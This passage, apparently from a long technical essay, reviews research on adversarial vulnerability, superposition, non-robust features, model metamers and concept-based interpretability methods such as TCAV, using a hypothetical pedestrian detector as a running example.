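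In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues avoided the proxy by studying a classifier's final layer, where each class has a known direction. In their toy task, all 1,000 attacks failed when the layer had one dimension per class. They also trained vision transformers, another common type of image network, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. When the classes were squeezed into two dimensions, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16.

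The two-dimensional network was only 58.7% accurate, so it is a poor model of the networks a manufacturer would use. In networks without a deliberate bottleneck, the correlation was 0.14 under light regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and 0.79 under heavy regularisation, which reduced the number of dimensions in use. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but do not claim that it is necessary. That seems right, but it is weaker than the title of Gorton and Lewis's paper suggests.

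### Which features adversarial training drops

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) uses the same toy network to study why adversarial training has this effect. The data contained 30 strong features, scaled by 6, and 70 weak ones, scaled by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, while the ordinary network kept all 100 features at two of them. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training removes non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to share the available dimensions.

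This would connect the data explanation to the interference explanation, but the result is largely due to how the data was designed. With these settings, the attack has a size of about 1 or slightly more, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker can therefore swamp any weak feature, and a network that drops one loses very little reconstruction accuracy. Elimadi also chose the four sparsity levels from the range where adversarial training consistently made the network drop more features, and says the strong and weak features only approximate robust and non-robust ones.

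Results from image classifiers are more mixed. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimated the number of features in a network from how evenly activity spreads across the entries of a sparse autoencoder. Adversarial training increased this number, sometimes doubling it, when networks had only two classes to tell apart, but reduced it by up to 60% when they had ten. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features while the deeper layers gained them.

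If adversarial training can make a network more robust while increasing superposition, superposition can't be the whole explanation. These counts depend on the autoencoder's settings, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using them only for comparisons. Their ResNet-18 result does not directly contradict Gorton and Lewis, who used a different measure and a network trained on ImageNet.

### Named features and a nameless trigger

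Interference would mean that accurate descriptions of every feature could still fail to explain why a network misses an object, though this is an inference that none of these papers tests. In the worked example, all 2,001 features could have accurate names, such as "upright outline", "kerb edge" and "wet asphalt", and an engineer could check each name against images. But the change that hides the pedestrian consists of a thousand tiny increases in features that have nothing visible in common. They share only a negative overlap with the outline direction, which is a property of the network's weights.

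One of Stevinson and colleagues' attacks shows the difficulty on a small scale. The alteration that made a network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". All four classes have names, but nobody would describe the altered photograph as showing a truck that looks less like a horse.

The bounding claim about such a detector could be false even if every naming claim were true. An engineer with access to the weights might still be able to state a limit in numbers. In the toy networks, directions calculated from the overlaps closely matched the attacks found by search, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. But this would be a limit on combinations of activations, which would mean little to an inspector looking at a road.

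This kind of interference may also matter less outside deliberate attacks. If the same changes of 0.02 had random signs across all 2,000 features, their effects would mostly cancel, and the outline reading would typically move by about 0.04 instead of 1. A compression update not aimed at the detector would therefore be unlikely to hide a pedestrian through interference alone.

### Faults in one set of weights

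Nakkiran altered images towards a wrong label in the usual way, but also required ten other networks, trained from different random starting points, to keep giving the right label. These alterations fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for the usual method. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with shifted labels. The new network gave the true label for 2.5% of ordinary test images and the shifted label for 75.9%, so it had learned the visible content and nothing useful from the alterations.

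Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile even when the task contains no fragile pattern. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel value. A ResNet-18 trained until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after changes of 0.01. A ResNet-18 trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

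*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls such cases adversarial bugs and estimates how common they are. The researchers trained four more copies of the attacked network from different starting points and compared the copies' average output on each original image and its altered version. They divided the difference by the typical difference between unaltered images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the alteration hardly changed the copies' output, which suggests a fault in the attacked network. A score near 1 means the copies also treated the altered image as another class.

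For an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 when each pixel value could change by at most 1/255. The share was 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The smallest changes that fool a network therefore tend to exploit faults specific to that network, while larger ones mostly change something that other networks also use.

The researchers also applied random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes to altered images. Alterations made by Nakkiran's method stopped working in about 86% of cases, with the network returning to the correct label, while ordinary alterations kept their target label 95% of the time. A moving car's camera takes many slightly different pictures of the same pedestrian, so an alteration of Nakkiran's kind would probably not hide her for long. An assessor has less reason to try to name a cue that disappears between frames.

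This method separates the faults of one network from whatever several networks share, but it can't distinguish a shared pattern in the data from shared interference. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks, attacks transferred 5% of the time when features occurred independently, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced the networks to arrange their features in nearly the same way. The relabelling results remain the best evidence for patterns in the data. Gorton and Lewis suggest, but do not test, that superposition could explain those results too, because attacks would contain interfering combinations of useful circuits.

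### Fragile parts of visible things

A fragile pattern in the data is easier to name if it belongs to something people can see. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* distinguishes non-robust features that respond to small parts of a recognisable thing, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, from those that respond to unrelated artefacts in the dataset. If the clothing texture comes from the camera's processing rather than the coat, a description of the texture would have to refer to that processing.

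To test whether fragile features are connected to robust ones, the researchers trained networks on relabelled images and tested them on images designed to carry only the features of a robust model. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should do no better than guessing, which gives 10% on CIFAR-10. Networks trained with random labels scored between 21% and 23% on most of these test sets. Those trained with deterministic labels, which rule out the leakage of robust features, scored between 11% and 14%.

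The second result is a cautious lower bound, because the visible features push those networks towards wrong answers. It supports some entanglement, though not much. The test images probably carry some fragile features too. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* offers the explanation that robust features are partly built from non-robust ones, which would be another form of entanglement. Neither finding shows that people could recognise the small parts on their own.

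### What adversarial training costs and what it leaves

Adversarial training is meant to remove the sensitivities without anyone having to name them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, with different limits on how much each pixel value can change.

| Training | Unaltered | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
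| Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 78.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% |

Accuracy under attack improves greatly, but the error rate on unaltered images doubles, from 5.9% to 12.2%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* reports that accuracy falls from 94.8% to 82.9%. These figures come from classifiers working on small pictures, so they do not carry over directly to a pedestrian detector. Still, a similar increase in errors would be serious for a braking system that is allowed to miss at most 7% of nearby pedestrians.

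The protection also fades as the changes get larger. With changes of 32/255, the adversarially trained network was only 1.4% accurate, and nearly all the successful attacks also affected its copies. The network still has shared features that an attacker can reverse, but only with a larger change.

Bereska and colleagues cite several studies in which robust networks have more interpretable features and agree better with human perception. Gorton and Lewis's proposed explanation is that adversarial training reduces superposition, so a single unit can respond to one thing with less noise from others. The way researchers inspect features probably contributes too. They often alter an image until a feature responds strongly. In an ordinary network, faint noise may be enough, and the resulting picture shows nothing new. A robust feature responds only to a larger change, so the picture is much more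 likely to contain something visible.

People can see many things they have no concept for. Suppose a robust detector compares the brightness of forty scattered patches, each with its own weight. Under Goh's formula, a feature is robust if it varies widely across ordinary images compared with how far an attacker can move it. The patches don't have to form an object to meet this condition. A person could see every patch and still be unable to say what the weighted sum represents. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that small, bounded changes are a very small subset of the changes a network should withstand, and that other families of useful but incomprehensible features may exist.

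Simpler activations don't always make a network easier to explain, either. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained (robust) versions of GPT-2 Small, a language model, on a task about identifying names. The robust version used 26% fewer sparse autoencoder features. Elimadi then looked for the smallest set of internal connections that would reproduce a given share of each model's behaviour. Reproducing 95% took 2,000 connections in the robust model and 16,000 in the ordinary one, but reproducing 85% took 1,000 in both. Language models may differ from vision networks here, but the result is a reason not to treat a cleaner set of features as a complete explanation.

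If the manufacturer retrained its detector this way, the detector might well keep working after the compression update, because it would depend less on faint textures. The declaration about upright outlines would need checking again, since the new detector may use different features. None of these experiments had people name a robust network's features and then apply the names to new images.

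## Checking whether such cues decide ordinary photographs

The manufacturer of the pedestrian detector could answer most of this evidence by pointing out that nobody is attacking its cameras. Neither the relabelling test nor a successful attack shows that a faint cue has ever determined the detector's output on an ordinary street photograph. As long as the faint cues agree with the visible ones, they may make no practical difference.

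To answer this reply, an assessor needs unaltered photographs in which a faint cue decides the network's output. *Natural Jammers*, a paper from October 2026, claims to have found thousands.

### Photographs that only a robust network gets right

The researchers used a second network to look for cues that people cannot see. They ran a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one on all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. The adversarially trained network depends less on fragile cues, so if it labels a photograph correctly and the standard network does not, a fragile cue may have misled the standard network. The two sets of answers divide the photographs into four groups.

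| Group | Standard network | Robust network | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Right | Right | 33,071 | 66.14% |
| Spurious | Right | Wrong | 5,002 | 10.00% |
| Jammed | Wrong | Right | 2,140 | 4.28% |
| Uninformative | Wrong | Wrong | 9,787 | 19.57% |

The jammed group made up 4.3% to 5.0% of the images in the main comparison, which covered three network designs and two kinds of adversarial training. Across all 17 robust networks, including two vision transformers, the range was 3.1% to 5.3%. The researchers call the misleading signal in these images a natural jammer and ran several experiments to find out what it consists of.

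The first removed fine detail. Any image can be broken down into patterns of different spatial frequencies, measured in cycles per image. A pattern with ten light and ten dark stripes across the picture has a frequency of 10, and the finest pattern possible in 224 pixels has a frequency of 112. When the researchers removed everything above 50 cycles, the standard network's accuracy rose from 0% to 31.8% on the jammed images and fell from 100% to 85.1% on the common images. When they removed everything above 30 cycles, accuracy on the spurious images fell to 23.7%.

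They then took the fine detail, everything above 50 cycles, from a jammed image and combined it with the coarser content of a randomly chosen common image. If the fine detail was misleading on its own, the network should often give the combined image the same wrong label. It did so for only 0.17% of pairs. The researchers conclude that the fine detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the image it came from, an effect they call spectral-spatial locking.

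Finally, they trimmed 2% off the edges of every image and enlarged the rest to the original size, a change that people would hardly notice. Of the 2,140 jammed images, 738 left the group, and 873 others joined it. The group lost about a third of its original members but grew by only 6%. Larger crops, up to 8%, replaced more of the members but still left between 2,250 and 2,300 images in the group. They call this the substitution paradox and argue that small transformations change which images fail without reducing the number of failures. If so, nobody could exclude the failures from a stated domain by listing the images or naming something they have in common.

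### The comparison with a second standard network

All of this depends on disagreement between two networks, but any two networks disagree about some images, even if they differ only in their random starting weights. *Natural Jammers* does not report how often two standard networks disagree, or how filtering and cropping affect the images they disagree on. Without that comparison, we can't infer much about fragile cues from the size of the jammed group.

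*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) supplies part of the missing figure. It compares a ResNet-50 with many other networks on ImageNet, including a second ResNet-50 that differed only in its random start. Exactly one of the two ResNet-50s was right on 8.5% of the images. Because they were about equally accurate, each was right on a little over 4% that the other got wrong. The jammed share for ResNet-50 is 4.28%. The training recipes differed, so the close match is only indicative, but we would expect a group of about this size even if nobody had trained a robust network.

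Their other comparisons support the same conclusion. A VGG-19 network was about two percentage points less accurate than the ResNet-50, but the reported figures imply that it was right on about 5% of the images that the ResNet-50 got wrong. For a vision transformer, the share was over 6%. Neither network had adversarial training.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from images that are hard to classify. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) compared 13 variants of ResNet-18 and found that all 13 were right on 48.2% of the ImageNet validation images and all were wrong on 14.3%. All the differences between the networks came from the remaining 37.5%.

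A rough calculation shows that borderline images alone could produce the turnover that the paper calls a paradox. Suppose that 8,600 of the 50,000 images are borderline, and that each of two networks gets each of these right half the time, independently. Then only the second network will be right on a quarter of them, or 2,150. Now suppose that cropping redraws both networks' answers on 45% of the borderline images. About 725 images leave the group and about 725 others join it, so the total stays at 2,150. These numbers are invented to resemble the published ones, so the calculation is not evidence about the real networks, but it produces the same pattern without assuming any fragile features.

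The recovery to 31.8% has a similar problem. The jammed images are by definition ones the standard network got wrong, so its accuracy on them starts at zero and any change to them can only raise it. For the same reason, accuracy on the common and spurious images can only fall. Removing the fine detail corrected about 680 jammed images and spoiled about 4,900 common ones. Some of the 680 may well have contained a misleading cue. To estimate how many, the researchers would have to filter images that one standard network gets wrong and another gets right, and see whether fewer of them recover.

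The low transfer rate does not settle the matter either. The rate would be low if fine detail misled the network only in its original position, but also if the original image was borderline and its fine detail never pointed to a particular wrong label. Both networks had labelled all the receiving images correctly, so many of those images probably contained strong evidence for the right answer. The researchers also report that recombining a jammed image's own two parts preserved the network's answer 99.9% of the time. This is a sensible check on the procedure, but it does not help decide between the two explanations, because recombining the parts restores the original image.

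The paper describes the errors on jammed images as often highly confident. The standard ResNet-50's confidence averaged 0.52 for its wrong answers, compared with 0.66 for its correct answers on the spurious images. Some errors must have been more confident than average, but the average is consistent with many of these images being borderline.

The spurious group is arguably more relevant to the manufacturer. A fragile cue can produce the right answer for a photograph, and the network would get these images wrong if a software update removed the cue. There are more than twice as many spurious images as jammed ones, but the difference between the two groups always equals the difference in accuracy between the two networks, here 5.7 percentage points. The spurious group is therefore larger because adversarial training lowers accuracy, which was already known. Discarding useful fragile cues may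 explain that loss of accuracy, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect, but the split cannot show that it does.

I would therefore not use the jammed images to rebut the manufacturer. The medical experiment by Mouton and colleagues is better evidence, because blur, noise and compression harmed ordinary networks much more than robust ones. Those changes happen without an attacker, although they still alter the image. An assessor with access to the detector could also run the missing comparison directly. They would train a second ordinary copy and a robust copy, then count how many of the pedestrians missed by the original each copy finds. The result would suggest that fragile cues are misleading the original detector only if the robust copy found more of them than the second ordinary copy did.

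### Fine detail beyond the band that people use

The filtering results also raise the question of whether the removed detail was invisible to people. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, cite a finding that people recognise objects mainly from a narrow band of frequencies, between 28 and 56 cycles per image. Noise severely impairs recognition within this band but has little effect outside it. In an image 224 pixels wide, the upper limit corresponds to one light and one dark stripe every four pixels.

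Removing everything above 50 cycles leaves most of this band intact, but removing everything above 30 cycles destroys nearly all of it. The drop to 23.7% on the spurious images therefore cannot show that the network was using cues unavailable to people, because the filter also removed the detail people depend on most.

Shao and colleagues measured how much networks rely on different frequencies by attacking them and examining how the attacks altered the images. An attack that can change an image only slightly should concentrate on the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. In all 11 networks they examined, the alterations had little power at the lowest frequencies and more towards the high ones. Seven of the networks had been trained to match activity recorded in regions of the human visual cortex. Those matched to later regions, which are more involved in recognising objects,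 were harder to fool. The alterations produced by attacking them also had less power above 56 cycles and more in the band that people use. The share of power in that band had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the gain in robustness.

Shao and colleagues tested whether using the same frequencies as people makes a network robust. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with versions in which only a chosen band kept its structure. Steering networks towards the human band did not make them more robust and sometimes made them less so. Steering them towards low frequencies made them only slightly more robust, even though it changed which frequencies they relied on much more than matching brain activity had. The correlation between robustness and frequency use was apparently a by-product of some other change.

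Frequency is still a useful term in a written description. People can understand "The detector is sensitive to detail finer than four pixels" even though it names no pattern, and an engineer can check it by filtering test footage and counting the missed pedestrians. However, the fact that a detector uses mostly coarse detail does not show that it is safe. Shao and colleagues' measurements also come from attacks, so they do not show which frequencies determine a network's output on an unaltered photograph.

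### Different images with the same internal response

The reverse of a hidden cue is also possible. An image can change so much that people no longer recognize it, while the network's internal response stays almost the same.

Vision scientists call stimuli "metamers" when they differ physically but look identical, such as two mixtures of light that excite the receptors in the eye equally. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded a network's activations for a photograph at one stage, then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. In the networks they studied, closely matching one stage also matches all the later ones, so the network gives both images the same label.

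A colour photograph 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 numbers, which one of the last stages of ResNet-50 reduces to 2,048 activations, so many different images must produce the same activations. A good recognition system needs this property, since it should still recognise a chair when the light changes. The important question is whether images that produce the same activations also look equivalent to people.

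Feather and colleagues tested this with ten standard vision networks, five of which had been trained on larger datasets. They accepted a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph, and only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than those of two random photographs match each other. About twenty people in each experiment looked at photographs and metamers and chose one of 16 categories for each. People recognised metamers from the early stages, which closely resemble the photographs. Recognition then declined from stage to stage and was close to chance, about 6%, at the last ones. Many of these late metamers look like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern.

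Networks trained without labels had the same problem. Adversarial training made metamers from late layers easier to recognise, though they remained harder to recognise than photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not help. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably have more recognisable metamers.

Other networks usually failed to recognise the late metamers of a standard ResNet-50 too. People's success at recognising a vision network's metamers correlated strongly with other networks' success. Feather and colleagues infer that much of the mismatch is specific to individual networks, rather than a general difference between machines and people. In this respect, metamers resemble Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which exploited faults in one set of weights.

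No camera will photograph a metamer, so these results do not answer the manufacturer's objection, but they do limit what an engineer can conclude from a description. Suppose an engineer examines hundreds of street scenes that produce a certain response in a late layer, and describes that response as "upright human outline". A metamer of one of those scenes would produce nearly the same response without containing a visible outline. The description could be accurate for street scenes and still be wrong about what is sufficient to cause the response.

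Feather and colleagues point out that a model could also pass the test by merely copying its input, because its only metamers would then be the original images. No one can generate metamers for an individual person's visual system, so people may have idiosyncratic ones too. The researchers doubt that such quirks are unavoidable, because changes to the models' training and design reduced them considerably.

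### Metamers that people or other networks can recognise

If the mismatch comes from the quirks of single networks, an image that matches several networks at once should look more like the original. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by cycling through a group of networks and adjusting the image for ten steps on each. With a group of four convolutional networks, the type that includes ResNets, even the late metamers were recognisable. Groups of robust convolutional networks gave recognisable, natural-looking images.

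Vision transformers behaved differently. Four ordinary transformers produced metamers that looked unnatural and were not recognisable. Robust transformers produced metamers that looked natural but scored low on recognisability. Lukas and colleagues scored recognisability by whether networks gave the metamer and the original the same label, and judged appearance with automatic measures of image quality. Feather and colleagues' results make it reasonable to use other networks in place of human viewers, but the transformer images are a reason to run a test with people as well.

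The convolutional result is encouraging for describing what networks have in common. It helps less with describing a particular detector, such as one used on its own in a car, because that detector still has its own quirks.

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, looked for the most extreme changes to an image that barely affect a network's response. They chose an output unit of a ResNet-50, such as the one for "cup", and an image that strongly activated it. They then used an evolutionary search to look for images that differed as much as possible from this one at a chosen stage while keeping the unit's activation close to its original level. Maximising the difference in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Maximising it at middle stages mostly changed texture, and at late stages mostly pose.

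Twenty-five people and several other networks then tried to classify the images. Images from an adversarially trained network were easier to recognise overall, as in the earlier study. But when the search worked on deeper stages, these images became harder to recognise, while those from the standard network became easier. Adversarial training seems to make a network respond more like people do to changes in pixels, but not to changes at a more abstract level.

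These images can't be compared directly with the earlier metamers, because Tausani and colleagues used an image generator trained on naturalistic pictures, whereas Feather and colleagues started from noise and avoided anything that would make the result look natural. The match was also looser. In a test on 77 output units of the robust network, with the difference measured in pixels, the new images reduced the unit's activation by 34% on average. Still, people could recognise some of the images that a standard network treats as similar, so the noise-like metamers are not the only images it treats this way.

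In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) changed photographs along directions taken from a robust ResNet-50, adjusting the size of each change according to whether people could tell the result from the original. People were less sensitive to changes in texture statistics from an early layer than to those from a late one. The researchers conclude that this network matches human vision less well in its early processing. Their conclusion is based on a few directions in one network, but the result fits the suspicion that networks register fine patterns that people miss.

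### Texture, shape and other cues that have names

Some differences between networks and people are easy to put into words. The best-known example is the claim that networks recognise objects by their texture and people by their shape. It comes from an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues (2019), who made images combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the surface of a clock. People tended to classify these images by shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tended to classify them by texture.

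In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) found several faults in that design. The texture also carried colour and pieces of outline, and it filled the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. More fundamentally, a network's choice between two conflicting cues does not show how much it depends on either of them when they agree.

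They therefore removed one kind of cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, and used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape, meaning the form of small parts. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges. Twenty people and a range of networks then classified the altered images into 16 categories.

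A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when texture was reduced and 83% when overall shape was disrupted, but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. People kept 76% when local shape was disrupted. A ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62%, so the architecture alone does not explain the weakness.

The 80% figure probably understates the importance of texture. Burgert and colleagues found that a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one in this experiment left about half of the texture in place, while shuffling a 6-by-6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. Because the two manipulations were not equally severe, the experiment cannot rank the cues precisely, but it does make the older claim look too simple. The ranking also varies with subject matter, since networks for medical images relied more on colour and networks for satellite and aerial images relied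 more on texture.

"Texture" in these experiments means a visible surface, such as fur or the face of a clock, and has little in common with the faint texture in the pedestrian example. Visible texture doesn't account for the metamers either. Feather and colleagues tested networks that depend more on shape because they were trained on images with altered textures, and the metamers from these networks' late layers were no easier to recognise.

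A network can therefore differ from people in ways that a fixed list of attributes could describe. If the pedestrian detector depended heavily on local shape, an engineer could write that it needs small parts to be in their usual arrangement, such as a head directly above shoulders. An inspector could then test it on people carrying boxes on their heads or walking behind railings, without knowing the network's weights.

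## Measuring how much of a network a fixed list of concepts explains

Knowing that a detector depends on the arrangement of small parts identifies one of its sensitivities, but not how many others it has. To measure how much of the detector's behaviour a list of concepts explains, an assessor has to choose the list, find where the network represents each concept, test whether each concept influences the output, and measure how much the list leaves unexplained. Network Dissection and TCAV, two of the best-known methods, omit the last step, which is needed to put a limit on how much of the behaviour the list misses.

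### Matching units to a list

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared the units of several networks with 1,197 concepts. Their image collection, Broden, combines datasets in which people had marked objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all image locations, and highlighted the regions above that level. For each concept, they then divided the area where the highlighted regions overlap the regions people had marked by the total area the two cover together. A unit counts as a detector for the concept with the highest ratio if that ratio is above 0.04.

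That threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so the choice matters little for comparing networks. The threshold is a weaker basis for telling an inspector what a unit does, especially because the method ignores all but the strongest 0.5% of the unit's activity.

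Raters judged labels for the units of one AlexNet that people had been able to interpret. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. The automatic labels did worse in the first layer, where raters accepted 37% of them and 82% of the human ones, because Broden had too few words for simple patterns. The researchers also replaced the 256 units of the last convolutional layer with random mixtures of those units, which preserves all the information in the layer, and found 80% fewer distinct concepts. This supports the view that single units are more meaningful than random directions, and it is better evidence than rows of pictures.

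A unit that matches a concept missing from Broden scores as badly as a unit that matches nothing. A unit that responds to the clothing texture in the pedestrian example could also be mislabeled as a detector for "coat", because the texture appears mostly on coats.

A unit's label also depends on the choice of images. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, applied Network Dissection to a scene classifier twice, using two parts of Broden. Of the 123 units they labelled, 60 received very different labels from the two sets. One was labelled "pool table" with the first set and "horse" with the second. A simpler method, which predicts the network's output from the objects present, explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one set, and by plaything and road with the other. The sets differ a good deal in content;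 dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images that resemble the network's training data, which for the pedestrian detector would mean street footage from the same kind of camera.

They also found that the concepts in an explanation are often harder for a network to detect than the class they are supposed to explain. On a scale that adjusts for how rare each label is, with 100% for perfect detection, the median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, compared with 39.9% for "toilet", 18.8% for "shower" and 11.1% for "bathtub". A network that recognises bathrooms more reliably than showers or bathtubs probably doesn't identify a bathroom by first finding those objects. The comparison somewhat favours the scene classes, because a whole network had learned them, while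 only a linear model on top of another network's activations had learned the concepts. Still, an assessor should report how well the network can detect each listed concept before using it in an explanation.

### Measuring influence with TCAV

A unit can match a concept and have no effect on the output. TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tests for an effect, and it lets the assessor define a concept with examples of her own. To test "upright outline" on the pedestrian detector, she would proceed as follows:

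1. Collect images that show upright outlines, and a set of random images. Kim and colleagues managed with 30 images per concept in one case.
2. Record the activations that both sets produce in a chosen layer, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept images and scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector v.
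3. For an image x of a pedestrian, let f(x) be the activations in that layer and h the function by which the rest of the network turns them into a score for "pedestrian". Compute the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v. This is the rate at which the score rises when the activations move a tiny distance in the direction of v.
4. Repeat this for every pedestrian image. The TCAV score is the fraction of images for which S(x) is above zero.
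5. Repeat the whole procedure with new random images, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5. If they don't, discard the concept.

In a layer with only two units, the concept vector v might be (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient of the pedestrian score for one image might be (3, 1). Then S(x) = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, which is positive, so a small step towards the concept raises the pedestrian score. If S(x) is positive for 950 of 1,000 pedestrian images, the TCAV score is 0.95.

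The last step, a significance test, is necessary because any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector. In one layer of a widely used classifier, "dotted" received a high score for zebras but failed the test, whereas "striped" passed.

The best evidence that TCAV measures influence comes from a controlled experiment. Kim and colleagues wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then tested each network on photographs without captions to estimate roughly how much it relied on the picture. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but for cucumbers some relied on the picture and others on the caption. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns.

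The score is limited even as a measure of influence because it counts only the signs of the derivatives. It would still be 0.95 if every derivative were a thousand times smaller. Using the size of the derivatives would not fully solve this. *Best of both worlds* (2021) points out that a derivative shows the effect of a slight further change in a concept, not how much the concept contributed to a decision. For example, a detector that is already certain about a clear outline may barely respond to a clearer one.

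The vector may also represent something other than its label. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first, presumably because of the suits in the example photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues used two sets of images to derive two vectors for each of 32 concepts. The vectors detected their concepts reasonably well, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, meaning they were almost at right angles. Two assessors using different photographs of chairs could therefore test nearly unrelated directions and both report a result for "chair".

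### From influence to coverage

Suppose the detector scores 0.95 for outlines, heads and legs. All three concepts influence it, but it may also depend on a texture that nobody tested. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, observe that ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still be far from sufficient to explain a prediction. They propose measuring how much of the network's accuracy survives when only the concept values are available:

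completeness = (accuracy recovered from the concepts − chance) / (network's accuracy − chance)

To measure the recovered accuracy, the researchers compute how strongly an image's activations point in each concept's direction and set small values to zero. They then train a small second network to rebuild the layer's activations from these values alone. Finally, they run the rebuilt activations through the remaining layers of the original network and measure how often it labels images correctly. If the original network is 90% accurate, guessing is 10% accurate, and the rebuilt activations give 70% accuracy, completeness is (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.75.

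One of their examples shows that judging concepts one at a time can mislead. In it, a network outputs "yes" whenever an odd number of concepts is present, and each concept appears independently in half of the images. Someone who knows every concept but one can only guess the output, so a list that omits a single concept has a completeness of 0, while the full list has a completeness of 1. TCAV might reject all of the concepts, because each one raises the score in some images and lowers it in others.

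No real detector works exactly like this, and the opposite problem is probably more common. Because the outline and the clothing texture almost always occur together, a list containing only the outline could recover nearly all of the detector's accuracy and so have a completeness close to 1. High completeness shows that a list is enough to predict the right labels on the test images, but not that the network uses nothing else. An assessor has to measure completeness again on images where one cue appears without the other, such as compressed footage.

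### Counting agreement on the errors

Completeness also compares the recovered answers with the correct labels, not with the network's own answers, so two lists can have the same completeness but differ greatly in how well they explain the network's mistakes. The table shows an invented case in which the network correctly labels 9,000 of 10,000 images in ten classes.

| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
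| Images labelled correctly from the concepts | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Completeness | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Network's errors reproduced with the same wrong label | 600 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |

List B reproduces fewer of the network's errors than random guessing among the ten labels, which would reproduce about 100. To get the number for a list, an assessor takes the images that the network gets wrong and counts how often the concept values lead to the same wrong answer. She should first refit the small additional network to match the original network's answers, because fitting it to the correct labels trains it to be right where the original is wrong. She should also count only images that were not used in the fitting.

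Misses are the most important errors for a pedestrian detector. Suppose a detector misses 700 of 10,000 pedestrians, and the concept values predict 800 misses, of which 350 are real. The list accounts for half of the real misses (350 of 700), and 44% of the predicted misses are correct (350 of 800). The assessor needs both figures, since predicting a miss for every pedestrian would catch all 700. The predictions agree with the detector on 92% of the pedestrians, slightly less than the 93% from predicting "found" every time.

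### Testing the measures on explanations of known quality

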